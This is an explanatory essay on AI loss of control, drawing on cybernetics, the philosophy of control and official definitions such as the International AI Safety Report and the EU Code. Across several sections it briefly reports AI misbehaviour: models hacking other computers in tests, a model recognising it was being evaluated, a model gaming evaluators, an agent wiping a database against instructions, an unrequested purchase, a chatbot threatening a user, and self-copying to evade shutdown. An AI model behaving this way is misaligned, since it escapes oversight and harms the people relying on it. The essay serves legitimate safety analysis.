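# Are humans in control of AI, and what would it mean to lose control?

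## What is the disagreement about?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), "loss of control" roughly means that people can no longer direct or stop advanced AI systems, or can no longer steer the events those systems influence. The worry is older than modern AI. *AI industry debate* (The Korea Times, 2026) recalled that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans. Less than a decade later, another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that humans would be unable to stop them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that a swarm of AI systems might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

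Nobody can say with much confidence how likely a loss of control is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews "threat models", or accounts of how control could be lost. In one of them, Cotra (2022) argued that the most straightforward way of building advanced AI would probably end in loss of control unless developers took specific countermeasures. Aguirre (2025) located the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Both arguments are about future systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, gave a less alarming assessment of the systems of early 2026. It found that relevant abilities had appeared in laboratory tests, mostly in rudimentary form, and that a loss of control would require a system to combine several of them over long periods in the real world.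 The report came out in February, before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

The engineer Edward A. Lee rejects the premise that humans have control to lose. "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have," he writes in *Are We Losing Control?* This prior-control objection differs from the more familiar sceptical view that people are in charge and will stay there. The Internet Governance Project, a group of scholars who study internet policy, holds that view. It argues that humans decide what tasks AI performs and set its objectives, that the machines have an off switch, and that a machine getting out of control is a case of human error. Lee and the Internet Governance Project both dismiss the alarm, but they can't both be right if they mean the same thing by "control". The disagreement is partly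 about how AI systems work and partly about what "control" and "we" mean.

### How companies build and release AI

The models at issue are general-purpose. The same model may draft a letter, write computer code and answer a question about chemistry, and nobody writes the rules for how it does these things. A model is a large network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Developers feed the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model by showing it further examples from a particular field, or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others based on human ratings or, in subjects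 such as mathematics, automatic checks.

Developers therefore choose data, rewards and tests, but cannot fully predict the behaviour that results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that place" had fitted its training equally well, and no test with the coin in its usual place could have shown which one the agent had learned. The Internet Governance Project's point that humans set the objectives is true of the reward a developer writes down, but less clearly true of what the trained model then does.

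A finished product also contains ordinary software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other components. A filter that blocks harmful requests is part of the software around the models, so developers can change it without retraining anything. They therefore control some parts of a product directly and others indirectly.

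A company's control over a model depends on how the company releases it. Many companies offer a model as a service, through an app or a programming interface, and keep the weights on computers they run or rent. They can watch how people use the model, update it, cut off a customer or withdraw it. Other companies publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can then modify the model as they like and strip out its safeguards fairly easily, and the company cannot take the files back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write, puts these open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Companies also use some of their models internally, and outsiders know little about how those models perform or what they do.

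Companies increasingly sell or use AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A person who asks a chatbot for advice reads the answer before anything happens, but an agent may book the trip, edit the file or send the message itself, possibly with nobody watching. How much an agent can affect depends heavily on what its operator connects it to. A customer-service chatbot has few ways to cause harm compared with an agent that can run code and rent computing power. Deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. In early 2026, OpenClaw, a free tool that lets anyone set up an agent, and its offshoots together became one of the fastest-growing open-source projects on record.

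### Control of what?

"Control of AI" can mean being able to direct, correct and stop a particular system. It can also mean control over how people develop and use the technology, including what companies build, how quickly they build it, and what everyone else uses it for. Sometimes it means control over how society changes as a result, for example in its labour market or elections.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a delivery driver to explain how control can sit at several levels at once. The driver steers the truck and stops it when a child runs into the road. But the driver did not design the brakes, and can only check them, use them and report a fault, while the company sets the route. So a person can have excellent control of a machine and almost none over how others build and deploy such machines. One can take the example further. Home delivery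 has changed shopping streets, but neither the driver nor the company decided how, since that depended on the habits of millions of customers and the rents that shopkeepers could afford. A town council may ban trucks from the centre even though none of its members can drive one, and the shops may still close.

The same gaps appear with AI. An office worker can stop a chatbot mid-sentence but has no say in what its maker will train next year. A legislature can forbid a use of AI without being able to operate a model.

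Chin and colleagues complain that writers on loss of control often blur two kinds of loss. Most of these writers mean losing control of the AI system itself, but they imply that people would also lose the ability to influence the world in the ways they want, and it is not always clear how the first would lead to the second. People can also lose that influence while the AI systems remain under control. Chin and colleagues mention courts flooded with fake evidence and research journals flooded with fake submissions, both produced with AI. Judges and editors then have less control over their own work, even though the systems that generate the fakes may be doing exactly what their users asked.

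The Internet Governance Project classifies control differently, by mechanism. In the first order of control, a single person or machine keeps to a purpose, as a guided missile homes in on the target its user designated. The second consists of languages, laws, prices and institutions, which coordinate what people do although no one directs them. The third is public policy, which intervenes in the other two, but only indirectly and within the limits set by imperfect knowledge and self-interest. On this account, no one has ever controlled a society the way a driver controls a truck, and AI is only a recent addition to systems that no one was directing.

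The two opening claims seem to conflict less once we distinguish the things being controlled. The warnings are mostly about particular systems, especially agents that their operators might be unable to stop. Lee's objection is mostly about the development of technology, which he thinks no one directs from above. A person could accept both. They do conflict when someone warns that humanity will lose control of the future, because then it matters a great deal how much control humanity had.

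### Who are "we"?

People discussing control of AI tend to say that "we" or "humans" have it or could lose it. Lee asks whether that means all 7.8 billion people alive when he wrote, or the engineers of Silicon Valley, the investors of Wall Street, or the politicians. This is a good question whatever one thinks of his conclusion, because control always belongs to someone, and these groups have very different amounts of it.

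A user can choose how to phrase a request, end a session or switch to a rival product. A user who has downloaded the model's weights can also retrain it. The company that trains a model picks the data and the rewards and decides whether to release it. A state can pass laws, buy systems for its own use and forbid others from using them. These parties often want different things from the same model. *Is human control over AI even possible?*, a personal newsletter by Giesea, mentions a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which objected to the use of its AI in weapons "without humans in the loop". If the department prevails in a dispute like that, the state gains control over what the models do and the company loses it. Humans are in control whichever side wins, but the people whom the weapons threaten have no say.

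The same question arises over who should evaluate AI. At a Harvard panel, Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, warned against letting a fixed list of organisations evaluate models (Simon, 2026, *Who's in charge here?*). He wanted members of the public to be able to report faults too. With an approved list, a few organisations, perhaps with more expertise, would decide what counts as a fault, and everyone else would have to rely on them.

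Humanity is the hardest case because it has no single will and no body that decides for all of it. Lee calls the idea of billions of people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd". Chin and colleagues are more willing to treat humanity as something that can have control, alongside individuals and organised groups. They point out that a group can pursue a goal without a chief or a vote. Mathematicians keep producing new mathematics, for example, though many of them never meet and nobody formally set the field that goal. An observer has to infer the goal from what they do, which Chin and colleagues concede is rather subjective. If a pattern that emerges from many people's separate actions can count as humanity's choice, then humanity has had some control over its course, but if a choice requires an actual decision, it is much harder to find an occasion when humanity controlled anything.

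### Alignment is something else

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what a specified person or group intends. As with control, we have to specify which people we mean. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A model that steers customers towards expensive products could match its developer's intentions but conflict with those of its users.

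Misalignment can arise even when nothing in the system malfunctions. In the coin experiment, the agent learned something other than what its trainers intended. Misalignment can also arise when the reward is a poor proxy for the real aim. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but no better at answering correctly. The evaluators meant to reward correct answers, but they could only reward answers that looked correct to them.

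Control concerns what people can bring about, so it is possible to have either alignment or control without the other. If an aligned system manages a warehouse and its owners stop supervising it, they still get what they want. But they may have no working way to correct the system if their plans change or it turns out to be less well aligned than they thought. A misaligned system may run on a computer with no internet connection and few permissions, while people review whatever it produces. Its operators do not get the behaviour they hoped for, but they can limit the damage and switch it off.

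Supervision would matter less if people could verify alignment, but at present they struggle to. When the testing organisation Apollo Research examined a version of Claude, the model's outputs often said that it was probably being tested, and Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. Researchers in a young branch of safety research called "AI control" look for ways to keep systems safe even if they are misaligned. "Control" has a narrower meaning there than in most of this dispute. The glossary of the *Singapore Consensus* also defines control narrowly, as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, and defines alignment as creating or modifying a system so that it meets the intended behaviour, goals and values.

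In everyday talk, people confuse misalignment with loss of control, and call an AI "out of control" when it has merely behaved badly. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and expose them. This was misalignment, because nobody had intended the output, but the company that ran the chatbot had not lost control, because it could still change it or take it offline.

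## What does it mean to control something?

The company that ran that chatbot was still in control of it, even though it had failed to prevent the threats. It had partial control, meaning that it could make good behaviour more likely but could not guarantee it. Complete control is the ability to determine every relevant outcome, whatever happens and whoever resists. If "control" always meant complete control, Lee would win his argument quickly, since nobody has complete control of a car either. Engineers and philosophers have spent decades defining control for other purposes, such as building autopilots and making sense of free will, and their definitions require much less than complete control.

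### Feedback

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who warned about intelligent machines, also founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Chin and colleagues summarise his 1948 account of control as the use of communication and feedback to regulate a system's behaviour towards a goal. The standard example is a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature, compares the reading with a chosen set-point, and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. Each new reading partly reflects what the heating has just done, so the thermostat keeps correcting its own errors, a process engineers call negative feedback.

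Feedback helps to distinguish controlling something from merely causing it. The philosopher Dennett (2019) illustrated the difference in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* by contrasting ballistic trajectories with remote control. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but cannot correct for a gust of wind once the shell has left the barrel, whereas someone flying a drone can correct its course until it lands.

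Winning's *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* takes a further condition from MacKay, who wrote in 1964 that a controller determines the form of an output without supplying all the energy for it. For example, a driver presses a pedal a few centimetres, and the engine supplies the energy to move the car. Winning adds that the changes a controller makes must be regularly related to what it detects. On this view, a controller can be much weaker than the thing it controls, as a rider is weaker than a horse, provided it can act on the right part of the mechanism.

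Control by feedback is never perfect. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the main theorists of cybernetics, explained why in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A thermostat that heats a bath of water cannot detect that someone is about to put a cold flask in it, and responds only when the water begins to cool. The more closely it holds the water to the right temperature, the less information it gets about disturbances, and if it held the temperature exactly, it would get none. Ashby did not think this mattered much in practice, because harm usually comes in degrees. An animal gets thirsty long before it dies of thirst, and this small error prompts it to drink before the harm is serious. But this works only if the early errors are survivable. A mouse has to react to the cat's approach, because by the time it feels the claws it is too late to escape.

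Feedback also does not make the goal a good one. Elkus's essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* notes that Wiener often referred to fables such as "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a novice enchants a broom to do his work and then cannot make it stop. Wiener also argued that a game-playing machine could learn to beat its designer, as long as the legal moves were knowable, a clear measure scored them, and the machine could adjust its play to score higher. So building a machine does not by itself give anyone control over what it does.

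### Controllability and observability

The aim of a control system is to make some output behave in a desired way by manipulating some input, according to a 1990 engineering textbook that Chin and colleagues quote. Whether anyone can do this depends on two properties of the system, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined around 1960. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if someone can work out its state by watching its outputs for a while.

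Suppose two rooms share a wall, and only the first has a heating and cooling unit and a thermometer. If the wall lets heat through, someone who knows how quickly it does so can bring both rooms to chosen temperatures, and can work out the second room's temperature from the way the first one warms and cools. If the wall is a perfect insulator, the second room is neither controllable nor observable, however powerful the unit is. Even when the wall lets heat through, the operator can make the second room warmer than the first only for a moment, because the heat flows back. Being able to reach a state therefore doesn't guarantee being able to hold it, and people who want control generally want both.

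Either property can exist without the other. Ashby gave the example of a railway signalman in fog, who can work his signals as well as ever but does not know where the trains are. A developer who can retrain a model at will but cannot tell what it has learned is in a similar position.

Controllability is the closest of these accounts to complete control, since it requires that the operator be able to bring the system to any state. But it is a property of a mathematical model, and the textbook version assumes that nothing disturbs the system and that inputs are unlimited, whereas a real heater has a maximum output. Engineers can still work with a system that fails this test if the part they cannot influence settles down on its own. They call such a system "stabilisable" and control the rest.

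### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A controller may have a working feedback loop and still have too few possible actions. Ashby studied this problem with a game played on a table of letters. One player, D (for disturbance), picks a row. The other, R (for regulator), sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
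|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always get outcome *a* by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R can get *b* or *c* just as easily. Ashby says that R has "complete control of the outcome", which is accurate in a game this small.

Now suppose that D has 12 moves, R has only 4 responses, and no response produces the same outcome against two different moves. Each response can then produce a given outcome against at most one of D's moves, so the 4 responses together can produce it against at most 4. At least 12/4 = 3 different outcomes therefore remain possible, however well R plays. With 6 responses the minimum would be 2, and R would need at least 12 to have a chance of reducing it to 1.

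Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities "variety", and usually measured it in logarithms, so that division becomes subtraction. His law of requisite variety is that V<sub>O</sub> cannot be smaller than V<sub>D</sub> − V<sub>R</sub>, where V<sub>D</sub>, V<sub>R</sub> and V<sub>O</sub> are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes. In the example, V<sub>D</sub> is 3.58 bits and V<sub>R</sub> is 2 bits, so V<sub>O</sub> is at least 1.58 bits, or three outcomes. Ashby stressed that the law concerns possible arrangements of a table and does not depend on experiment, so no new device can overturn it.

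The law sets only a minimum, so a controller with a thousand responses will still fail if none of them leads to the desired outcome. The condition about repeated outcomes also matters, as one of Ashby's exercises shows. A butler is expecting a guest but doesn't know which of three it will be. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only two drinks for the three possible guests, because sherry suits both men. The whisky adds to his variety but doesn't help him, since none of the guests drinks it.

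The Principia Cybernetica project's page *The Law of Requisite Variety* makes a related objection to Ashby's slogan that only variety can destroy variety. A bacterium looking for food has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet it copes with a complicated environment of poisons and opportunities. This is a fair objection to the slogan, but the theorem still holds. Ashby gave a version of it for cases where one response produces the same outcome against several disturbances. If each of the 4 responses does this against 3 of the 12 disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls to one. He also discussed defences that need no skill, such as the tortoise's shell, which turns many different blows into the same negligible disturbance.

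A controller with less variety than the system it controls cannot determine everything the system does, but it may still be able to secure the outcomes that matter. If three outcomes remain possible and all three are acceptable, the controller has succeeded. For example, an off switch has only two positions and a computer has an astronomical number of possible states, but cutting the power stops the computer in nearly all of them. This control fails if the program has a way around the switch, such as copying itself to another machine before the power is cut.

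Another of Ashby's exercises concerns a general facing an army of ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers can each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits per letter, which gives him 576,000 bits a day. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Both figures fall short of the ten million bits a day he would need for complete regulation of the battle, although generals have won wars with worse communications.

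Ashby argued from the law of requisite variety that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was that of one man, although people often called his control total. He admitted that the claim still had to be tested. It does not measure how much damage a dictator can do, and it leaves out the officials who carry out his orders. If we count those officials as part of the controller, its variety rises enormously, but the dictator then depends on what thousands of other people are willing to do.

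### Control without intervention

Ashby's regulator is always acting, but philosophers have paid more attention to what someone in control *could* do. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett proposed that A controls B when A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A must therefore want something, which is why gravity does not control a falling stone. Because only normal states count, a driver can control a car without being able to make it fly. The definition is still strict. A driver on a wet road may be able to reach most of the car's normal states but not all, and it would be odd to say that she has no control. It seems more sensible to ask how many of the states she can reach, and how dependably.

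Kearns's poster *Control* defines control as a matter of degree. On this definition, an agent controls a state of affairs to the extent that the agent's wants make it probable and cause it in the right way. The last condition is meant to exclude flukes. Suppose a waiter wants to spill soup on a rude customer, and the thought makes him so nervous that his hands shake and he spills it. His wanting to spill the soup caused the spill, but he did not control it.

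Harry Frankfurt's paper "The Problem of Action" (1978) describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. He is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the brake or turns the wheel. Gravity alone moves the car, yet Frankfurt says the movement is still under the driver's guidance, because he is ready to intervene and could do so more or less effectively. This seems to conflict with the idea that a controller must cause the result. One way to reconcile them is to say that the driver is running a feedback loop, in which he monitors the car and repeatedly decides to leave it alone. If he fell asleep, the loop would stop, and he would no longer be in control even if the car followed the same path. He would also have no control if someone had cut the brake line and disconnected the steering, even if he were alert.

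The political philosopher Philip Pettit is interested in how control held in reserve affects the people subject to it. A rider who gives a horse free rein lets it choose its own way, but he can still pull on the reins whenever he likes. Similarly, Pettit holds that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because she can do as she pleases only as long as he allows it. The master doesn't need to watch her as closely as Frankfurt's driver watches the road, as long as he could step in if he chose.

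Neither Frankfurt nor Pettit thinks control requires a guaranteed result. The driver might skid when he brakes, and the horse might bolt. But it is hard to tell from the outside whether someone has reserve control. If a rider has not used the reins for years, the horse may no longer respond to them, yet the rider will look fully in control until he pulls on them.

### Setting and achieving goals

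All these accounts leave out where the goal comes from. Ashby openly acknowledges that, throughout his book, he takes the regulator's goal as already determined by outside considerations. Chin and colleagues think this is inadequate for AI, which may affect what people want as well as whether they get it. They also think that engineering definitions fit a petrochemical plant better than they fit a school teacher or a political party, both of which can be in control of something.

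Under their own definition, published in July 2026, whoever is in control can choose goals that are realistic but "not a foregone conclusion", and can then reliably achieve them. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states, so "keep the office within two degrees of 20°C" counts as one goal. Aiming to travel faster than light does not put anyone in control, because that goal is unattainable. Winning an honest lottery does not count as control either, because the winner did not achieve the win reliably. Nor does having the goal that the sun will rise tomorrow, because it will rise anyway.

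Chin and colleagues call whoever sets a goal the "entity" and whatever the entity uses to achieve it the "system". The two can overlap. When the United States decided to put a man on the moon, the government set the goal and was also part of the system that achieved it, along with up to 400,000 workers. Chin and colleagues list four requirements for being in control.

*Goal setting.* An entity must be able to set and change its goals. A job applicant who keeps getting rejected may send more applications, or may decide to retire early instead. Goals form a hierarchy. Ideals are at the top and explain why the other goals are worth pursuing, followed by strategic, tactical and operational goals. An entity can often abandon a lower goal without giving up the higher goal it served, as when a shop changes its stock to stay profitable.

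The system must have a *control loop*, in which it repeatedly senses its surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes. This is Wiener's idea of feedback, in a form that also applies to institutions. Chin and colleagues, borrowing a theorem by Conant and Ashby, add that whoever decides needs a good enough model of the surroundings to predict what an intervention will do. The decision can be to do nothing, so Frankfurt's driver meets this condition.

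Chin and colleagues refine Ashby's law of requisite variety by separating what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will actually do (its effective variety). Only effective variety counts towards control. A boiler may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but if its settings never let it run at full power, the room will still be cold. Control also depends on timing. A thermostat that measured the temperature once a year would be useless, and a democracy that held elections too rarely, with no way to remove a leader in between, would struggle to correct its mistakes.

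*Goal alignment.* Two goals are aligned, in their sense, if actions that pursue one help to achieve the other. This is broader than AI alignment and applies to any organisation with people in it. The delivery company needs its drivers to want to arrive on time, at least while they are at work, but unrelated goals, such as learning the guitar, don't matter to it.

These last two requirements are in tension. A driver with more discretion can deal with more surprises, such as a closed road, but also has more ways to depart from what the company wants. Tight rules reduce that risk but leave the driver less able to handle surprises. Chin and colleagues cite Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which keeping control at a higher level requires giving up some control at a lower one. For example, a manager who dictates every step to a team of researchers is likely to get worse research.

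They explicitly rule out "absolute control", for reasons that follow from the four requirements. No goal is certain to be achieved, no loop runs without faults, no system can respond to every disturbance, and delegating work means handing over some power. A shepherd with a dog, for example, controls the flock without directing each sheep.

### Is that control, or power, or success?

A definition of control that covers shepherds, thermostat owners and nation states might be too broad. In particular, it might equate control with success. Chin and colleagues address this worry for single cases by saying that an entity can be in control of a goal and still fail to achieve it, as long as the goal was realistic and the system had a high chance of working. For example, a good surgeon does not lose control of an operation merely because the patient dies. But over many cases, reliability is a rate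 of success, and Chin and colleagues let those who set the goal decide what rate is good enough. The owner of a server that works 95 per cent of the time could then claim to control it while its customers claimed the opposite. Both would be right by their own standards, so it is better to state the success rate.

The worry about power is more serious. Political theorists distinguish "power to" do something from "power over" someone, and the ability to set and achieve goals sounds much like "power to". Chin and colleagues chose this focus deliberately, because control over a particular thing may not give people what they want. A farmer who controls his fields and has an excellent harvest will still go hungry if he cannot cook. But a child whose parents reliably buy her whatever she asks for also sets and achieves goals, with her parents as the system. Pettit would object that the parents are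 in control, because they could refuse tomorrow. The definition can accommodate this objection only if "reliably" means that the child would get what she asks for even if her parents changed their minds. It should mean this, because otherwise anyone with a generous master would count as being in control.

People can also raise their score by wanting less. In the formal version of the definition, an entity is in control if it only ever sets realistic goals and has systems that can reliably achieve them. A prisoner who has given up on wanting anything more than a second blanket, and can usually get one by asking, seems to meet this definition. Chin and colleagues say that being in control implies the freedom to set goals, so they could reply that the prisoner isn't free to set other ones. In that case, control depends on the range of goals he could achieve if he adopted them, rather than on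 how well he achieves the ones he has.

The breadth of the definition is most problematic in one of their own examples. Google DeepMind says it is working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people across most tasks. Chin and colleagues write that the company can be said to be in control because it is making meaningful progress towards that goal. The company may be in control of *building* AGI, but it could still be unable to direct the AGI once it existed, and most warnings about AI are about this second kind of control.

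Their remedy is to speak of being in control of a particular goal. An entity can be in control of one goal and not another, even when one goal is part of the other. For the dispute over AI, it seems best to keep their four requirements as an account of how control works, but to define control slightly more narrowly, as the ability to bring about and maintain outcomes one has chosen. Anyone making a claim about control then has to specify who has it and over which outcomes.

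### How control varies

Control can vary in more than those two ways. Kearns lists three ways control over an object comes in degrees: how effective it is, how fine it is, and how far it extends. Understanding disputes about AI requires a longer list, which is easier to illustrate with a dam than with a computer.

The person who works a dam's sluice gates has some control over the river below, while the people who live beside the river have almost none unless they can put pressure on the water authority. The operator controls the river's level but not the rainfall, and he controls the level only within limits. In an ordinary winter he can hold it between two marks, perhaps to within a few centimetres, but in an exceptional flood the water will come over the top of the dam whatever he does.

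Control depends on reliability and speed as well as range. Gates that jam one time in fifty give him less control than gates that jam one time in a thousand, even if both sets can hold back the same flood. If the gates take an hour to open and a flood arrives in twenty minutes, he has plenty of control over slow changes but very little over fast ones. Ashby argued more generally that a regulator that cannot respond before the outcome begins to take shape cannot regulate perfectly, and can at best limit the damage.

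Exercising control can require a sacrifice, which is easy to overlook because a description of what someone is able to do leaves it out. The operator can make room for a flood by emptying the reservoir in advance, but if the flood never comes, he has wasted water that farmers needed. Similarly, a company may be able to switch off an AI model within minutes and still hesitate because its customers' businesses depend on it. Whether more control is worth the sacrifice is a separate question, and the philosopher Sven Nyholm doubts that control is always good to have. Complete control would be unlimited in range, perfectly reliable, instant and free of any sacrifice, and nobody has it over anything.

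Finally, control can be direct or indirect. The operator controls the river directly by moving the gates, while the water authority controls it indirectly by telling the operator what to do. tsvibt (2022), writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, describes this as a line of control, in which X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. Indirect control can also use incentives instead of orders. Chin and colleagues mention a delivery company that offers its drivers a bonus for meeting a target, which changes what the drivers decide but leaves the decisions to them. Indirect control lets an authority manage far more rivers than its own staff could watch, but it works only while the people in between understand what the authority wants and are able and willing to do it. The authority can lose control of a river if the operator falls asleep, even if he has kept it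 within its banks for years with hardly any checks.

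## What do the main definitions say is lost?

People who define loss of control of AI disagree about whether it happens when humans stop supervising a system, when some threshold is crossed, or only when control can't be regained. In other industries, the term often covers brief events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, found that it can mean a car or an aircraft leaving its intended path. A driver who corrects a skid after a second has still lost control for that second. Several of the main definitions for AI are far more demanding.

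### Official definitions

The most widely cited definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, and it changed between editions. The 2025 edition defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control" and there is "no clear path" to regaining it. Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether the definition covers cases where people could regain control, but only with great difficulty. The 2026 edition includes those cases, since it describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible".

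Neither definition requires a disaster. The 2025 edition compares loss of control to computer viruses, which have long spread widely and almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The 2026 edition focuses on severe scenarios and distinguishes them from current cases of AI misbehaving, such as the chatbot that threatened its user.

The word "anyone" also narrows the definition. If thieves steal a model and run it on their own computers, its developer has lost control of it, but this doesn't meet the definition because the thieves still control it. The 2025 edition did describe how one person could deliberately put a system beyond everyone's control by instructing it to resist interference and ignore later requests.

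Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the 2026 wording and describes what "extremely costly" might involve. In the mildest class of incident, operators isolate some systems and monitor others more closely. In the worst, governments cut power to critical infrastructure and accept catastrophic damage to prevent human extinction. Gruetzemacher also argues that preparation, such as fitting energy infrastructure with physical shutdown controls that people operate, can make recovery extremely costly instead of impossible.

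*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older phrase "no clear path to regaining control", but refers to "human control" instead of "anyone's" control.

The European Union defines loss of control quite differently in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition in full. It refers to risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists possible causes, including misalignment, deception and self-replication. It does not require the loss to be permanent.

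The "or" makes this definition ambiguous. It could mean that people lose control of a model only when they lose all three abilities, to direct it, modify it and shut it down, or that losing any one of them is enough. Stix and colleagues test the broader reading on two real cases. A coding system wiped a company's live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. In both cases people had failed to "reliably direct" the system. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code is meant to cover such cases, because it classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. This seems a fair reading of the whole Code, but the limit comes from a different part of it, and the definition itself doesn't mention scale.

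A 2025 bill by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a broader and vaguer definition. It covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", exceeds the scope its operators intended, or subverts a shutdown mechanism. It also covers unpredictable behaviour "so as to be harmful to humanity". If that phrase applies only to unpredictable behaviour, the definition includes a chatbot that replies in French to a user who asked for English.

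California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must identify, respond to and report. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, argue that neither this law nor the EU Code defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight. A company and a regulator could agree on all the facts of an incident and still disagree about whether the company had lost control.

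Companies' own safety policies, as Chin and colleagues describe them, are largely about warning signs. Meta's 2026 policy focuses on ways the company could fail to understand and oversee its systems. It lists abilities that would make this more likely, including a model's awareness that someone is testing or monitoring it. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy deals with misaligned models that could undermine human control. xAI, which makes the Grok models, treats loss of control and malicious use as the two main categories of risk, and measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Such measurements may show that a loss of control has become more likely, but they can't establish that one has happened, since a model could flatter all its users and remain entirely under xAI's control.

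### Apollo's three grades

To work out what researchers mean by losing control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions, which came from the EU Code, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the 2025 Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. Only 12 of the scenarios were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They rated these 12 on *severity*, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and *persistence*, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They derived three grades from the result.

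A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, the US government's 2011 threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues do not count a deviation as a loss of control.

*Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fit this category. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people manage to take the affected systems offline.

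*Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible. The other four scenarios are strict losses of control, and all end in human extinction.

Each scenario is scored from 0 to 100 using the formula 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(damage in dollars) / log<sub>10</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>). Damage of $1 scores 0 and damage of $550 trillion scores 100. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and the least damaging of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71.

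This method has two weaknesses. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes of the graph, severity and persistence. They consider the two roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios, but the graph then has no place for an event that is permanent but mild, such as a harmless virus that nobody can eradicate. They also infer that the term excludes minor events, because no concrete scenario in the literature was minor. But people who write about the dangers of advanced AI have little reason to describe something like a lost database in detail. Stix and colleagues also make a better argument for the narrow usage, which is that if people call every mishap a loss of control, they may stop taking the warnings seriously.

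### Yampolskiy's four types of control

Apollo's grades depend on the damage done. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) instead classified control by how a system responds to what people want. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* summarises his four types. To illustrate them, suppose a manager tells her AI assistant to clear her afternoon.

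Under *explicit control*, the assistant follows the order literally and deletes everything, including a hospital scan she has waited months for. Under *implicit control*, it applies common sense, so it moves the meetings and leaves the scan alone. Under *aligned control*, it models her intentions, so it might postpone a delivery that would have woken her because it infers that she wants to rest before a night flight. Under *delegated control*, it clears the afternoon without waiting for an order because it believes she would approve.

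Yampolskiy considers explicit control unsafe because a system that obeys orders literally can do harm. Explicit control also can't be complete, because no system can obey the order "Disobey me." He counts full delegation as a loss of control because the system no longer follows anyone's commands. Between these extremes, a developer can reduce the harm from badly worded orders by letting the system interpret them more freely, but then has less say over what it does.

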